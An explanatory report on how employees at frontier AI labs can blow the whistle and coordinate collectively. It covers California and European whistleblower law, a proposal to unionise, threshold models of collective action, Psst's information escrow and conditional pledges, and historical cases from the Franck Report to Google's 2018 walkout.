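Suppose a large lab in California promises in its published framework to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, but releases one without running the test. Five employees find out: two safety testers, two engineers who train models, and the manager of the testing team, who can hire and discipline people. They write to the board, then to the state attorney general, and then talk to a journalist.

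| Step | Safety testers | Training engineers | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | SB 53 probably protects them | Section 1102.5 probably protects them | SB 53 probably protects her |
| Attorney general | SB 53 protects them | Section 1102.5 protects them | SB 53 protects her |
| Journalist | Labour law might protect them | Labour law might protect them | No clear protection |

The table applies if each of them reasonably believes the company broke its framework. If the company never promised the test in its framework, the engineers lose most of their whistleblower protection, and the testers and the manager have to show a catastrophic risk.

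Protection for writing to the board is slightly uncertain because neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 mentions directors. The board as a whole controls the company, so it very likely has authority over its employees. A court might view a private conversation with one outside director differently. It shouldn't matter if the directors already know about the test, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that section 1102.5 protects people who report something their employer already knows.

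Labour law may also protect the testers and the engineers at this stage, depending on what they write. A memo that asks for more staff and protection from retaliation is more likely to be protected than one that discusses only biological weapons. The manager can't rely on labour law, but the others shouldn't lose its protection because she takes part.

The report to the attorney general is the safest of the three. Federal trade-secret law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The company may still accuse employees of collecting documents they didn't need for the report, so it is safer to take only the necessary ones.

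The interview is much riskier, because neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects it. The testers and engineers may have a case under labour law if they describe pressure on staff and reveal no secrets, but probably not if they hand over internal test results. Their earlier reports remain protected, but the company can now argue that it fired them because of the interview. In a case under SB 53, it would have to prove this convincingly, and a newspaper article quoting its confidential documents would help.

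The five would be better protected if they followed the same sequence in London or Dublin. British law can protect a disclosure to a journalist if the worker has already told the employer or regulator substantially the same thing, reasonably believes it to be true, isn't acting for personal gain, and acts reasonably in the circumstances. EU law can protect it if the authorities don't respond properly within the time limit, usually three months. In both places the manager has the same protection as her staff. However, the employees in London would have to show a danger to health or safety or a breach of a legal duty, and a company's voluntary promise to run a test might not create a legal duty.

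Colleagues may sensibly agree to the first two steps but refuse the third. An organiser who asks them only whether they are "in" could lose people who would have signed the memo, or surprise people who didn't expect to appear in a newspaper.

### The argument for a union

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks AI lab employees should use labour law to make demands about safety. He suggests that two or more employees declare themselves a group, which doesn't need "union" in its name. He doesn't expect them to hold an election and win formal recognition. The group could demand independent evaluators by a fixed date, information about how the company uses its computing power, or fairer procedures for dismissals.

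He is right that a group doesn't need recognition to be legally protected. He also accepts that strikers lose their protection against dismissal if their cause has nothing to do with working conditions, and he suggests several causes that are related to them. Whistleblower protection and staffing are good examples, but automated AI research is less certain. Employees may well organise against losing their jobs to AI, but if their demand to stop a training run mentions jobs only in its last sentence, the Labor Board might not be convinced that it concerns working conditions.

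Alexander doesn't discuss the exclusion of supervisors. This is a serious omission because his argument relies on the bargaining power of top researchers, many of whom probably supervise others. They may be too valuable to fire, as he argues, but they would have to rely on that instead of legal protection.

His main example, in which researchers refuse to work on a type of model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, also has a problem. Employees who refuse one task but continue with the rest of their paid work generally have no protection, because the Labor Board treats this as a partial strike. To be protected, the researchers would have to stop work completely. The company could then hire permanent replacements, though if the strike was protected, it would have to offer the strikers their jobs back as positions opened.

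One of his better arguments is that employees should organise even if they already trust their executives. A company struggles to make believable promises if nobody inside can enforce them, and a staff organisation willing to protest publicly could make those promises more credible. But US law forbids companies to control or fund labour organisations, so an "OpenAI Research Council", a name he suggests, would be open to legal challenge if executives helped to run it and it negotiated working conditions with them.

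### Could unions agree to what companies can't?

Alexander's most ambitious claim is that unions at rival labs could agree to slow research when antitrust law prevents their employers from making such an agreement. If Sam Altman said that OpenAI had to build a dangerous model before Anthropic did, OpenAI's organisers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would also strike against building it. Each company would then worry less about falling behind.

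Congress exempted much union activity from antitrust law in 1914 and 1932. In 1941 the Supreme Court confirmed that the exemption generally covers a union that pursues its own interests and doesn't combine with "non-labor groups". Two groups of employees who independently promised to strike would have a much stronger antitrust defence than two chief executives who made the same agreement.

The exemption weakens if employers take part. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against a union that had joined manufacturers and contractors to keep competitors out of New York City's market for electrical equipment. In 1965 it held that a union can lose its exemption by agreeing with one group of employers to impose terms on others. If Altman and Dario Amodei privately encouraged the agreement, a court could see it as a deal between the companies, with their staff as intermediaries. Alexander acknowledges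 in a footnote that his example may be on the edge of legality, depending on whether it looks like a "nod-and-wink deal".

Protection also depends on what the employees demand. Agreements about wages and hours receive the most protection. An agreement about which models companies may build limits competition between their products, so the employees would need to connect it closely to their own work. A shared demand that no researcher be forced to approve an untested model seems easier to defend than a demand to ban the model.

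Alexander thinks the sanctions would probably be weak if the agreement were illegal, and that a court case might take longer than the development of human-level AI. The first point is doubtful, since companies that lose money from an antitrust violation can sue for three times their losses. He may be right that prosecutors and labs would hesitate to take popular safety researchers to court, but that hesitation wouldn't legally protect an employee who joins.

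### Union drives so far

Google has the clearest precedents. In January 2021, employees of its parent company announced the Alphabet Workers Union, which also admits contractors and has no company-wide formal recognition. The union is close to what Alexander recommends, though it covers a far broader workforce than AI researchers.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 Google DeepMind employees in London had sought to join the Communication Workers Union. The drive began with ethical objections to the company's defence contracts, its links to the Israeli government, and Google's decision earlier that year to drop its promise not to develop AI for weapons. British law makes it unfair to dismiss someone for joining a union, whatever their reasons for joining, but protects strikers only if their dispute is mainly about employment matters such as pay, conditions or dismissals.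 The DeepMind employees could therefore recruit colleagues over military work more safely than they could strike over it.

No union drive at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have become public by November 2026, although Alexander's post gave an email address for employees interested in organising.

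## How can employees avoid having to go first?

Ten people at a lab may all be willing to report the same danger but stay silent because each is waiting for someone else to go first. Whistleblower lawyers call this the first-mover problem. Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive, waited many months for a colleague to step forward before he gave journalists more than 100,000 company records, according to *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

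A third party can collect reports or signatures in private and release them only when there are enough. Nobody appears to have documented a group at an AI lab that formed this way, so the arguments for it rest mostly on mathematical models and on experience in other settings.

### How one person can stop ten

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will act.

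Suppose ten employees are considering a public letter that criticises their lab, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The employee with a threshold of 0 signs whatever the others do. The one with a threshold of 1 sees that signature and signs too, which is enough for the employee with a threshold of 2. This continues until all ten have signed.

If the employee with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and the other nine stayed the same, the letter would end with one signature. The first employee would still sign, but everyone else would need to see at least two signatures. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6.

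Granovetter compared two almost identical crowds of 100 potential rioters. He pointed out that a newspaper would describe a riot by radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other. Similarly, a letter with a single signature is poor evidence that only one employee is worried.

The spread of the thresholds can matter as much as their average. Granovetter modelled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds averaged 25 and followed a bell curve. When the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was just below about 12.2, around six people acted. When it was slightly higher, nearly everyone did, because there were then enough bold people to set off the rest. An organiser may therefore achieve more by finding one or two unusually bold colleagues than by making everyone slightly braver. In the letter that stalled at one signature, one new colleague with a threshold of 1 would get everyone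 to sign.

The model depends on people being able to see how many others have acted, which they can with a public petition but not with a confidential memo. Waiting for others to sign also doesn't explain every missing signature. The Pacing the Frontier petition had more than 1,100 signatures on its launch day, so most employees who didn't sign probably had some other reason.

### Why colleagues misjudge one another

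People can estimate their colleagues' thresholds only from what those colleagues say and do, which may be misleading. The economist Timur Kuran based a theory of revolutions on preference falsification, in which people publicly support something they privately oppose. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he argued that each person weighs the discomfort of pretending against the punishment for being honest. As open opposition grows, honesty becomes safer, so more people stop pretending.

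Kuran used this theory to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. Since citizens had hidden their opinions from one another, nobody could tell how little it would take to start a mass protest. But the theory is difficult to test. If discontent is invisible, a researcher can claim that it existed before any revolution and that it exists now in any country that looks calm.

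An AI lab employee who is worried about a launch may say in a meeting that the plan looks fine. Colleagues who share her worry may then think they are alone and say the same. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

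This is weak evidence about frontier labs. "AI workers" is a much broader group than frontier lab staff, and someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated accuracy figure counts toward the 82% as much as someone who kept quiet about a dangerous model. Staying silent is also milder than preference falsification, because a silent person hasn't claimed to agree.

An organiser can't easily correct these misjudgements by asking around. Colleagues who hide their views from managers may hide them from the organiser too, and anyone the organiser asks could reveal the plan.

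### Why one friend may not be enough

Damon Centola and Michael Macy examined how behaviour spreads between friends in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007). They called a virus or a piece of news a simple contagion, because one contact is enough to pass it on. Risky or controversial behaviour is often a complex contagion, which people adopt only after several of their contacts have.

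People may wait for more than one of their contacts to act before they do, for four reasons. Some actions become more worthwhile as more people take part. A claim is easier to believe when several people vouch for it. Unusual behaviour seems more acceptable when several people do it. Emotions such as anger can build up as people express them to one another.

Centola and Macy simulated the spread of behaviour through artificial networks. They found that ties between distant groups spread news quickly but may do little to spread complex contagions, which are behaviours people adopt only after several of their contacts have. Such a tie usually provides only one contact. For example, a Google engineer whose only friend at OpenAI has signed a risky letter may hear about it within the hour, but if she needs two friends to sign first, she will wait. In a team of six close colleagues who each need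 two others to sign first, two signatures are enough to bring in the other four.

In a later experiment, Centola (2010) placed 1,528 volunteers in online networks and recorded who registered for a health forum after their contacts had. About 54% registered in networks where people's contacts also knew one another, compared with 38% in networks with random ties. The result supports the idea that people are more likely to join when several of their contacts already have. But joining a health forum is harmless, so the experiment doesn't show how much confirmation people need before they risk their jobs.

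By analogy, a coalition that wants to grow beyond the safety team should probably approach two or three people in one other team together, rather than one person in each of three teams. But an employer can more easily identify signatories who cluster in one team.

### What an information escrow does

An information escrow lets people take the first step without anyone else seeing it. *Information Escrows* (2012), by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, developed the idea, with sexual harassment as one of its main examples. A victim deposits an allegation with a third party, who passes it on only if someone else makes one against the same person. This lets victims who would never report alone agree in advance to report with others.

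An escrow for a lab could hold information or promises. If it holds information, the holder looks for two or more reports about the same problem, which suits employees who have each seen only part of a decision. Employees can also make promises, often called conditional pledges, to sign a letter or take some other action if enough colleagues do the same.

A holder can run a conditional pledge in three steps:

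1. Each employee privately states the smallest total number of signatories, themselves included, with which they would sign.
2. The holder finds the largest number n for which at least n people stated n or less.
3. The holder publishes the names of those people, or nothing if there is no such number.

Suppose ten employees each state the smallest group of signers they would join, counting themselves, and their answers are 3, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6, 8, 8, 12 and 15. If they had to sign in public one at a time, nobody would sign first, because even the most willing want to be in a group of at least three. The table shows what the holder finds, and what would happen if one of the people who said 3 had said 9.

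| Size of group (n) | People who stated n or less | The same, if one 3 becomes a 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |

In the middle column, the count reaches n at 3, 5, 6 and 8. The largest of these is 8, so the holder releases eight names. In the last column, the count never reaches n, so the holder releases no names.

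The collapse in the second version is easier to follow if the holder starts with all ten people and removes anyone whose condition fails. The people who said 12 and 15 drop out first, which leaves eight. That is too few for the person who said 9, and the remaining seven are too few for the two people who said 8. With five left, the person who said 6 drops out, and with four left, so do the two people who said 5. The last two people both said 3, so they drop out too.

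An escrow therefore doesn't remove the fragility that Granovetter described, but it can succeed where a public letter would not have started. To get the same eight people to sign in public, an organiser would need two more colleagues willing to sign regardless of how many others did.

The arrangement also makes employees less tempted to leave the work to others. In the first version, if any one of the eight refuses to take part, the group loses more than that person's name. If the person who said 6 refuses, the holder releases five names instead of eight. If one of those who said 5 refuses, the holder releases three, and if one of those who said 3 refuses, the holder releases none. They can't know this in advance because the numbers are private, but each has more reason to think that joining matters than the 1,101st signatory of a petition does.

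Someone who wants to sign should also state her number honestly. If she understates it, the holder may publish her name in a smaller group than she can accept, and if she overstates it, she may miss a group she would have been happy to join.

Employees may care more about who signs than about how many do. One might sign only if a particular senior researcher does, and another only if at least two people from outside the safety team do. The holder can still start with everyone and remove those whose conditions aren't met, as long as adding a person never makes anyone else less willing. The method can therefore fail if an employee refuses to sign alongside a certain colleague.

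### Psst's digital safe

The closest thing to a working escrow for lab employees is the safe run by Psst, a nonprofit founded in September 2024 by three people with experience supporting whistleblowers. The safe opened in January 2025. Psst's funding proposal, *Re-inventing Whistleblowing as Collective Action*, lists a $400,000 grant and $16,000 from individuals. Psst had five employees, supported by a network of outside lawyers, according to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025).

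An employee deposits information or a concern through a website, using a personal device. Depositors can ask to speak to a lawyer straight away or only if someone else raises a related concern. They can stay anonymous, but the lawyers need a way to reach them, such as a new email address.

Psst matches deposits by hand. Depositors label their information with the name of the organisation, the department and the type of concern, and the legal team searches these labels. If two deposits seem to match, a lawyer decrypts them to check and then contacts each depositor separately. Neither learns who the other is unless both agree, and Psst says that depositors can walk away at any point.

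Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer and co-founder of Psst, told GIJN that the organisation had received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 from employees who used a test version of the safe. The matching system had found at least one employee who shared an anonymous colleague's concerns. Most people wanted to talk to a lawyer right away instead of waiting for a match.

These figures cover the technology industry and government, so the number from frontier labs, which nobody has published, must be smaller. The figures suggest that free legal advice has so far helped insiders more than the matching has. Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, contacted Psst, which helped him find a lawyer for his lawsuit against Meta over alleged security flaws.

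The small number of matches isn't surprising, because the safe needs many users to work well. Suppose ten people at a lab know about the same problem. If each has a 2% chance of depositing a report, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do so is only 1.6%. If each has a 20% chance, it rises to 62%. Few people will want to wait for a match when the odds are so low, which keeps the odds low. Waiting could also do harm when the danger is urgent, since an employee who would otherwise have gone to a regulator may leave her report in the safe until after the launch.

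### The researchers' pledge to stop work

No comparable service appears to exist for conditional pledges at AI labs, but *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes such a pledge. Researchers would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for a set number of months if "at least N employees from each of the frontier AI labs" promised the same. The proposal was partly inspired by biologists who voluntarily stopped working towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

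Researchers could keep the promise by taking leave, walking out, or coming to work but doing only safety research. An organiser would first survey lab employees to learn which version they might accept, then collect pledges on a secure website. Pledgers would give their real names and prove where they worked. The site would keep the names confidential until the condition was met, but publish a running total for each lab under labels such as "Org A".

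The totals would help pledgers prepare as the number neared N, and might persuade hesitant colleagues that others were serious. They could also discourage people. If the site showed 27 pledges at a lab with thousands of employees, executives could cite the figure as proof that hardly anyone supported a pause. The proposal's answer is that a failed pledge would show governments that they can't leave the industry to regulate itself. But a low total might just as well mean that researchers think the danger is small, or that they don't trust the website.

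The biggest weakness is the condition that every company on the list must reach N. The provisional list has seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Even if each independently had an 80% chance of reaching N, there would be only a 21% chance that all seven would. The chances for Alibaba and DeepSeek are probably much lower, because researchers in China may face government scrutiny as well as the loss of their jobs. Leaving out the Chinese companies would make the condition easier to meet, but some Western researchers might then refuse to pledge, because they would expect the Chinese companies to catch up.

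A single N for everyone also wastes some people's willingness to act. If N is 100, a researcher who would stop work alongside 50 colleagues at her lab has to wait, and one who would stop only alongside 200 won't pledge at all. Letting each person choose their own number would avoid this, though it would make the campaign harder to explain.

Stopping work is far riskier than signing a letter. Employees who pledged to stop could lose their jobs and visas, and those who came to work but refused part of it would generally have no protection under US labour law. The proposal does not solve the problem of proving that those who pledge are employees, and its author was not in a position to lead the project.

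### Groups that support employees without matching them

The Information describes the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) as a Berlin organisation that studies whistleblower protections at AI companies, campaigns for better ones and supports individual insiders. AIWI directs people to free legal advice before a crisis. Its clearest published result concerns OpenAI's whistleblowing policy. AIWI quotes The Information's finding that OpenAI partly or fully addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations when it revised the policy in January 2026.

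AIWI and Blueprint for Free Speech have also collected 22 whistleblower cases from AI and technology companies. Sixteen are anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, about safety risks and leadership at Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A worried employee can see from a collection like this that other people have already gone first, which may help even if she never meets them. Nobody can use it to work out how often speaking up succeeds, because the number of missing cases is unknown.

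The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which Pamela Mishkin announced in September 2026, instead wants employees to work together openly or at least know one another. The Irish Times describes it as one of several groups that AI researchers created, and quotes its aim of helping workers "hold a company to its safety commitments".

Neither a list of founders nor a membership figure appears to be public. Secrecy makes sense for a group whose members could lose their jobs, but an employee considering joining can't tell whether she would be the tenth member or the thousandth. An employee who would join only if many others already had may need that information to decide.

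Colleagues who meet can check one another's evidence, become friends and feel obliged to help if one of them gets into trouble. Psst's safe lacks these advantages because it deliberately keeps depositors apart, so each depends on a lawyer's judgement that the others are genuine. Employees could use both approaches by getting legal advice in private and meeting other people only once they have decided what they are willing to do.

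Two older services help whistleblowers but don't look for colleagues who share their concern. Jones reports that the Signals Network offers whistleblowers legal support, housing and mental health care, and that SecureDrop connects anonymous sources with journalists.

### Can the employer still work out who reported?

An escrow hides people until their information is released, but it can protect them much less afterwards. In one of Psst's first cases, a group of former Microsoft employees revealed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies while promoting it as a way to cut emissions. Gibson told Time that Microsoft couldn't immediately identify where the information came from, so it couldn't go after one individual.

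Microsoft is very large, and these people had already left. At a lab, perhaps eight employees know about a skipped safety test. If one of them reports it, an executive guessing at random has a one-in-eight chance of picking the right person. If three report it, the chance of picking one of them is three in eight. The executive can't be sure of finding all three, but each report may refer to a different document whose access records the company can check.

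A holder can reduce this danger by asking how many people knew about the problem and setting the required number of reporters accordingly. Three reporters out of 80 are much harder to identify than three out of eight. The lawyers can also leave out revealing details or give the report to a regulator in confidence. But nothing will hide the members of a four-person team well, so they may be better off reporting under their own names to an authority, where whistleblower law protects them.

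### Trusting the holder

Depositors also have to trust whoever holds their secrets. Time noted that a Psst lawyer has the key to decrypt deposits and that an opponent could sue to get it. Psst promises to fight this, and legal privilege should protect what depositors tell its lawyers. But privilege wouldn't stop a hacker, and Psst leaves the labels it uses for matching unencrypted so its legal team can read them.

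Engineers at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) have built tools that would require less trust. ASML's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes a safe that first checks whether a disclosure comes from a real insider, then stores it in a form that nobody can read until enough matching disclosures arrive. The software encrypts each disclosure, splits it into fragments and sends them to independent servers. A hacker or a court that got hold of one server would have only fragments.

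The engineers also found ways to check someone's employer without learning their name. ASML's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* explains one in which the employee receives a unique code disguised as a grocery list and sends it from a work email address. The company's mail system automatically adds a cryptographic signature that proves the message came from a company account. An employer that keeps copies of outgoing email could still look for grocery lists sent to an unfamiliar address.

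These tools are prototypes, and Psst doesn't appear to have put them into regular use. Depositors would also still have to trust people, though different ones. Someone would have to choose servers whose owners won't collude against the depositors, and most employees couldn't check the code themselves. A lawyer who can read the reports is a greater risk to secrecy, but she can notice when two deposits with the same label are unrelated.

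Whoever holds conditional pledges for a letter that never appears still knows who was willing to sign it. That information is especially sensitive. Setting an expiry date and deleting unused pledges would limit the danger.

### False deposits

A company could try to use an escrow to find its critics. For example, an investigator might deposit an invented concern about a skipped test and ask to be contacted if there is a match. Verifying employment would not stop this, because the investigator works for the company.

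Psst's rule that depositors don't learn each other's identities limits what a company investigator posing as a depositor can discover. But if a lawyer called the investigator about a match, the company would learn that somebody else had reported a similar problem and could start looking for that person. Lawyers can make this deception harder by questioning both depositors about details before telling either that there is a match.

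False pledges are more dangerous, because they can trigger a release. In the version of the ten-person example where the holder releases nothing, a manager could secretly add a false pledge with the number 3. Nine pledges would then have numbers of 9 or less, so the holder would publish nine names. Eight would be genuine, and one of those eight people agreed to sign only as part of a group of nine.

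The best protection is probably a second confirmation. Once the holder has found a large enough group, a lawyer can contact each person, check who they are, and ask them to confirm within a day. If anyone withdraws, the holder recalculates before publishing anything. Frightened people could back out and cause the whole group to collapse, but nobody's name would have been published. The extra work for the holder would be manageable with ten people but difficult with a thousand.

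### When several reports count as one

Coordination also weakens the evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab hid a dangerous test result, and that an employee is five times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. After one report, the regulator should raise the estimate to about 36%. Two independent reports would raise it to 74%, and three to 93%. But if the second and third employees are only repeating what the first told them, the estimate should stay at 36%, however many people sign.

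Real groups usually fall somewhere in between. Members may have seen different things but influenced one another's interpretations, or left out details that didn't fit. A company's lawyers will also ask whether the witnesses agreed on their story beforehand.

An escrow can produce better evidence than a jointly written memo, because each person deposits a report before knowing what anyone else has said. If the holder records when each report arrived and keeps the original wording, the regulator can later see that the accounts were separate. Two employees could still have heard the same rumour, so the lawyers should ask each of them how they know.

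The labels also have to be specific. ASML's prototype counts two reports as matching if they name the same company and the same type of issue, such as "AI safety". If a lab has 5,000 employees, and each has a 0.1% chance of submitting a mistaken report under that label in a given year, there is a 96% chance of at least two mistaken reports that year, which the system would treat as a match. If the label referred to one test that only ten people knew about, the chance would be about one in 22,000. Callisto, the escrow for sexual assault allegations that Psst loosely copied, avoids much of this problem by matching on details that identify the accused person.

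Narrower labels also have a drawback, because two employees may describe the same problem differently and never be matched. One might call it a skipped test and the other an unauthorised launch. A human lawyer can recognise that both descriptions refer to the same problem, so there is good reason to keep one involved even if software does the first search.

Employees who have already talked to one another can still keep their accounts somewhat independent. Before they draft a memo, each of them can write down what they saw firsthand and what they only heard. They can then attach these statements to the final version.

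## How do these groups compare with other high-risk collective action?

Most research on recruitment into dangerous collective action is about people who confront a government or hostile strangers. AI lab employees confront their own employer, often over technical questions that outsiders can't easily judge. Four earlier groups of technical insiders were in a similar position: atomic scientists in 1945, rocket engineers in 1986, intelligence staff in 2002 and Google employees in 2018.

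The four cases can be compared with protest movements and AI labs on six features: how bad the likely harm is, how well members already know one another, how easily they can leave, how easily the organisation can replace them, how much secrecy they need, and how much outside institutions support them. The comparison is only an analogy. It also relies on famous cases, at least three of which are famous partly because management ignored or punished the people involved. Historians had less to write about when managers quietly took their engineers' advice.

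### The Chicago scientists, 1945

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago worked on the fissile material for the first atomic bombs. Its work had slowed by June 1945, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes the laboratory's scientists turning to the bomb's consequences while colleagues at Los Alamos hurried to finish it.

The laboratory's leadership prompted the first joint report. On 2 June 1945 the physicist Arthur Compton briefed staff on the findings of the government committee advising on the bomb, which led to "a flurry of activity", according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. James Franck, a Nobel laureate, chaired a committee of seven that finished its report nine days after the briefing. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed first demonstrating the bomb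 in an uninhabited area.

Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was out of town. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) adds that Compton attached a note criticising the committee's reasoning, and that Stimson may never have seen the report.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then wrote a petition to President Truman. The first version asked him not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war, and 59 people at Chicago signed it. To broaden support, Szilard accepted that the United States might use the bomb if Japan knew the terms of surrender and still refused them (*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*). The milder final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was dated 17 July and had 70 signatures including his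 own, a net gain of only eleven.

Only two of the seven scientists who wrote the Franck Report, Szilard and J. J. Nickson, are among the 70 who signed the petition. The other five had already opposed a surprise attack in writing, so they probably weren't indifferent. They may have thought they had said enough, or preferred a committee report to a petition. At least 20 of the 70 had the title of junior scientist or research assistant, so the petition didn't depend only on people with secure reputations.

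Individual physicists carried the petition to other sites. Eugene Wigner took it to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where 67 people signed a separate text asking for a demonstration. Gest writes in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that he found this out when he looked up the page with his own signature. Edward Teller was supposed to collect signatures at Los Alamos, where the bomb was being built, but J. Robert Oppenheimer talked him out of it, so the petition didn't circulate there. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) adds that the army told most workers only what they needed for their own jobs, so many didn't know they were working on a bomb and could not have signed.

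Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, where an assistant filed it away, and Truman never saw it. The colonel who forwarded it had assured his superior that the scientists' papers generally supported the plan to use the bomb. He relied on a poll at Chicago in which 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender before full use. Gest points out that a magazine later counted that 46% among the 72% who favoured a demonstration.

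Officials later compiled lists of the Chicago signatories that marked each person as "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, thinks the lists were meant for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven. The museum says that few signatories continued in weapons work after the war. Some could not get a security clearance, but others refused the work on moral grounds, so the number who suffered for signing is unknown.

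### The Thiokol engineers, 1986

Morton Thiokol built the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's Robert Ebeling learned that the temperature would be far below freezing before the next morning's launch of Challenger. He called several engineers, including Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, to a meeting. They worried that the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape.

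These engineers already worked on the same problem and had seen the same soot on recovered rockets, so they agreed within an hour without needing to be persuaded. Ebeling phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, who told him to involve Bob Lund, the vice president of engineering. That evening Lund presented NASA with a joint recommendation not to launch below 53°F (12°C).

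NASA officials objected, and one said he was "appalled". Thiokol asked for a private discussion. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, about ten engineers and four senior managers took part. Boisjoly testified that only he and Thompson kept arguing vigorously. They stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. A senior manager then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and Lund changed his position. McDonald refused to sign the launch approval, so another Thiokol vice president, Joe Kilminster, signed it. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board.

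Boisjoly said that no engineer spoke in favour of launching at any point. The engineers therefore stopped acting as a group when managers were in the room, even though none had switched sides. The Online Ethics Center records that Ebeling agreed with the objectors but did not confront management that night, and that he said ten years later he should have done more. Boisjoly also accused the general manager of later treating other engineers' silence as support for the launch.

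The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch do not seem to have considered going over their managers' heads. Boisjoly wrote in *Professional Responsibility and Conduct* that they all kept to the chain of command. They had only hours, and no outside body was standing by to hear from them.

After the accident, McDonald interrupted a closed hearing of the commission to reveal that Thiokol had advised against launching. Thiokol soon gave him and Boisjoly new jobs without direct dealings with NASA. The commission's chairman called the apparent retaliation "shocking", while a Thiokol executive said, "We haven't demoted anyone" (the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*). Two senators heard the same denial and still had doubts (the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*). A member of the House proposed barring Thiokol from future NASA contracts.

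The two men's careers then diverged. KPBS's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021) says that Thiokol relented, made McDonald a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly said McDonald had only got his old job back. He wrote that account by early 1989, so the promotion may have come later, but the two accounts also disagree about who led the redesign. Boisjoly found the hostility at work unbearable. Some colleagues thought the testimony was damaging the company, and executives kept him away from NASA. He went on sick leave within six months of the accident and never returned.

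### The National Security Agency complaint, 2002

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, developed two competing systems for analysing internet data around 2000. Bill Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Ed Loomis worked on or promoted ThinThread, which concealed Americans' identities. The agency chose the other system, Trailblazer, which cost much more. The three men retired in October 2001, alarmed that the agency was using their technology on Americans, according to the Cato Institute.

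In September 2002 the retirees complained to the Defense Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, together with Diane Roark, who worked for the House Intelligence Committee and had supported ThinThread. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA manager, helped them. The members of this coalition had fought on the same side of a bureaucratic dispute for years. The retirees knew the technology, Roark knew Congress, and Drake still had access to the agency.

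The complaint led to a formal audit. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004) reports that NSA's management disagreed with many of its findings, and that many interviewees asked the auditors not to identify them for fear of reprisals from management. They were willing to give evidence in confidence but are not known to have joined the complaint, so in a count of members they would look like people who stayed out.

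The members had talked about going to the press, which Wiebe called "the nuclear option". Drake eventually contacted a newspaper reporter without telling the others, according to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017). In 2007 the FBI searched the homes of everyone who had complained, and in 2010 prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed and he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour, but he had lost his government career and by 2017 was working in an Apple store.

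Drake's decision may not have caused the searches, since the FBI was mainly looking for whoever had told The New York Times about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. But investigators already had a short list of known critics. According to WhoWhatWhy, the five later sued, alleging among other things that the government had cancelled their security clearances and that they had lost jobs as a result. If that is right, the three who retired before complaining were less protected than they might have thought.

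### Google's letter and walkout, 2018

In spring 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's Project Maven drone contract. The letter, which began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," circulated on the company's internal network, where employees were used to arguing openly about its decisions. Roughly a dozen employees resigned.

The walkout, on 1 November, was about sexual harassment. The New York Times had reported a week earlier that Google paid a departing executive $90 million after finding a misconduct claim against him credible, although he denied it. Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, set up an internal mailing list, and more than a thousand colleagues joined within days. The organisers estimated that 20,000 people walked out worldwide, about a fifth of the workforce, compared with the roughly 5% who had signed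 the Maven letter.

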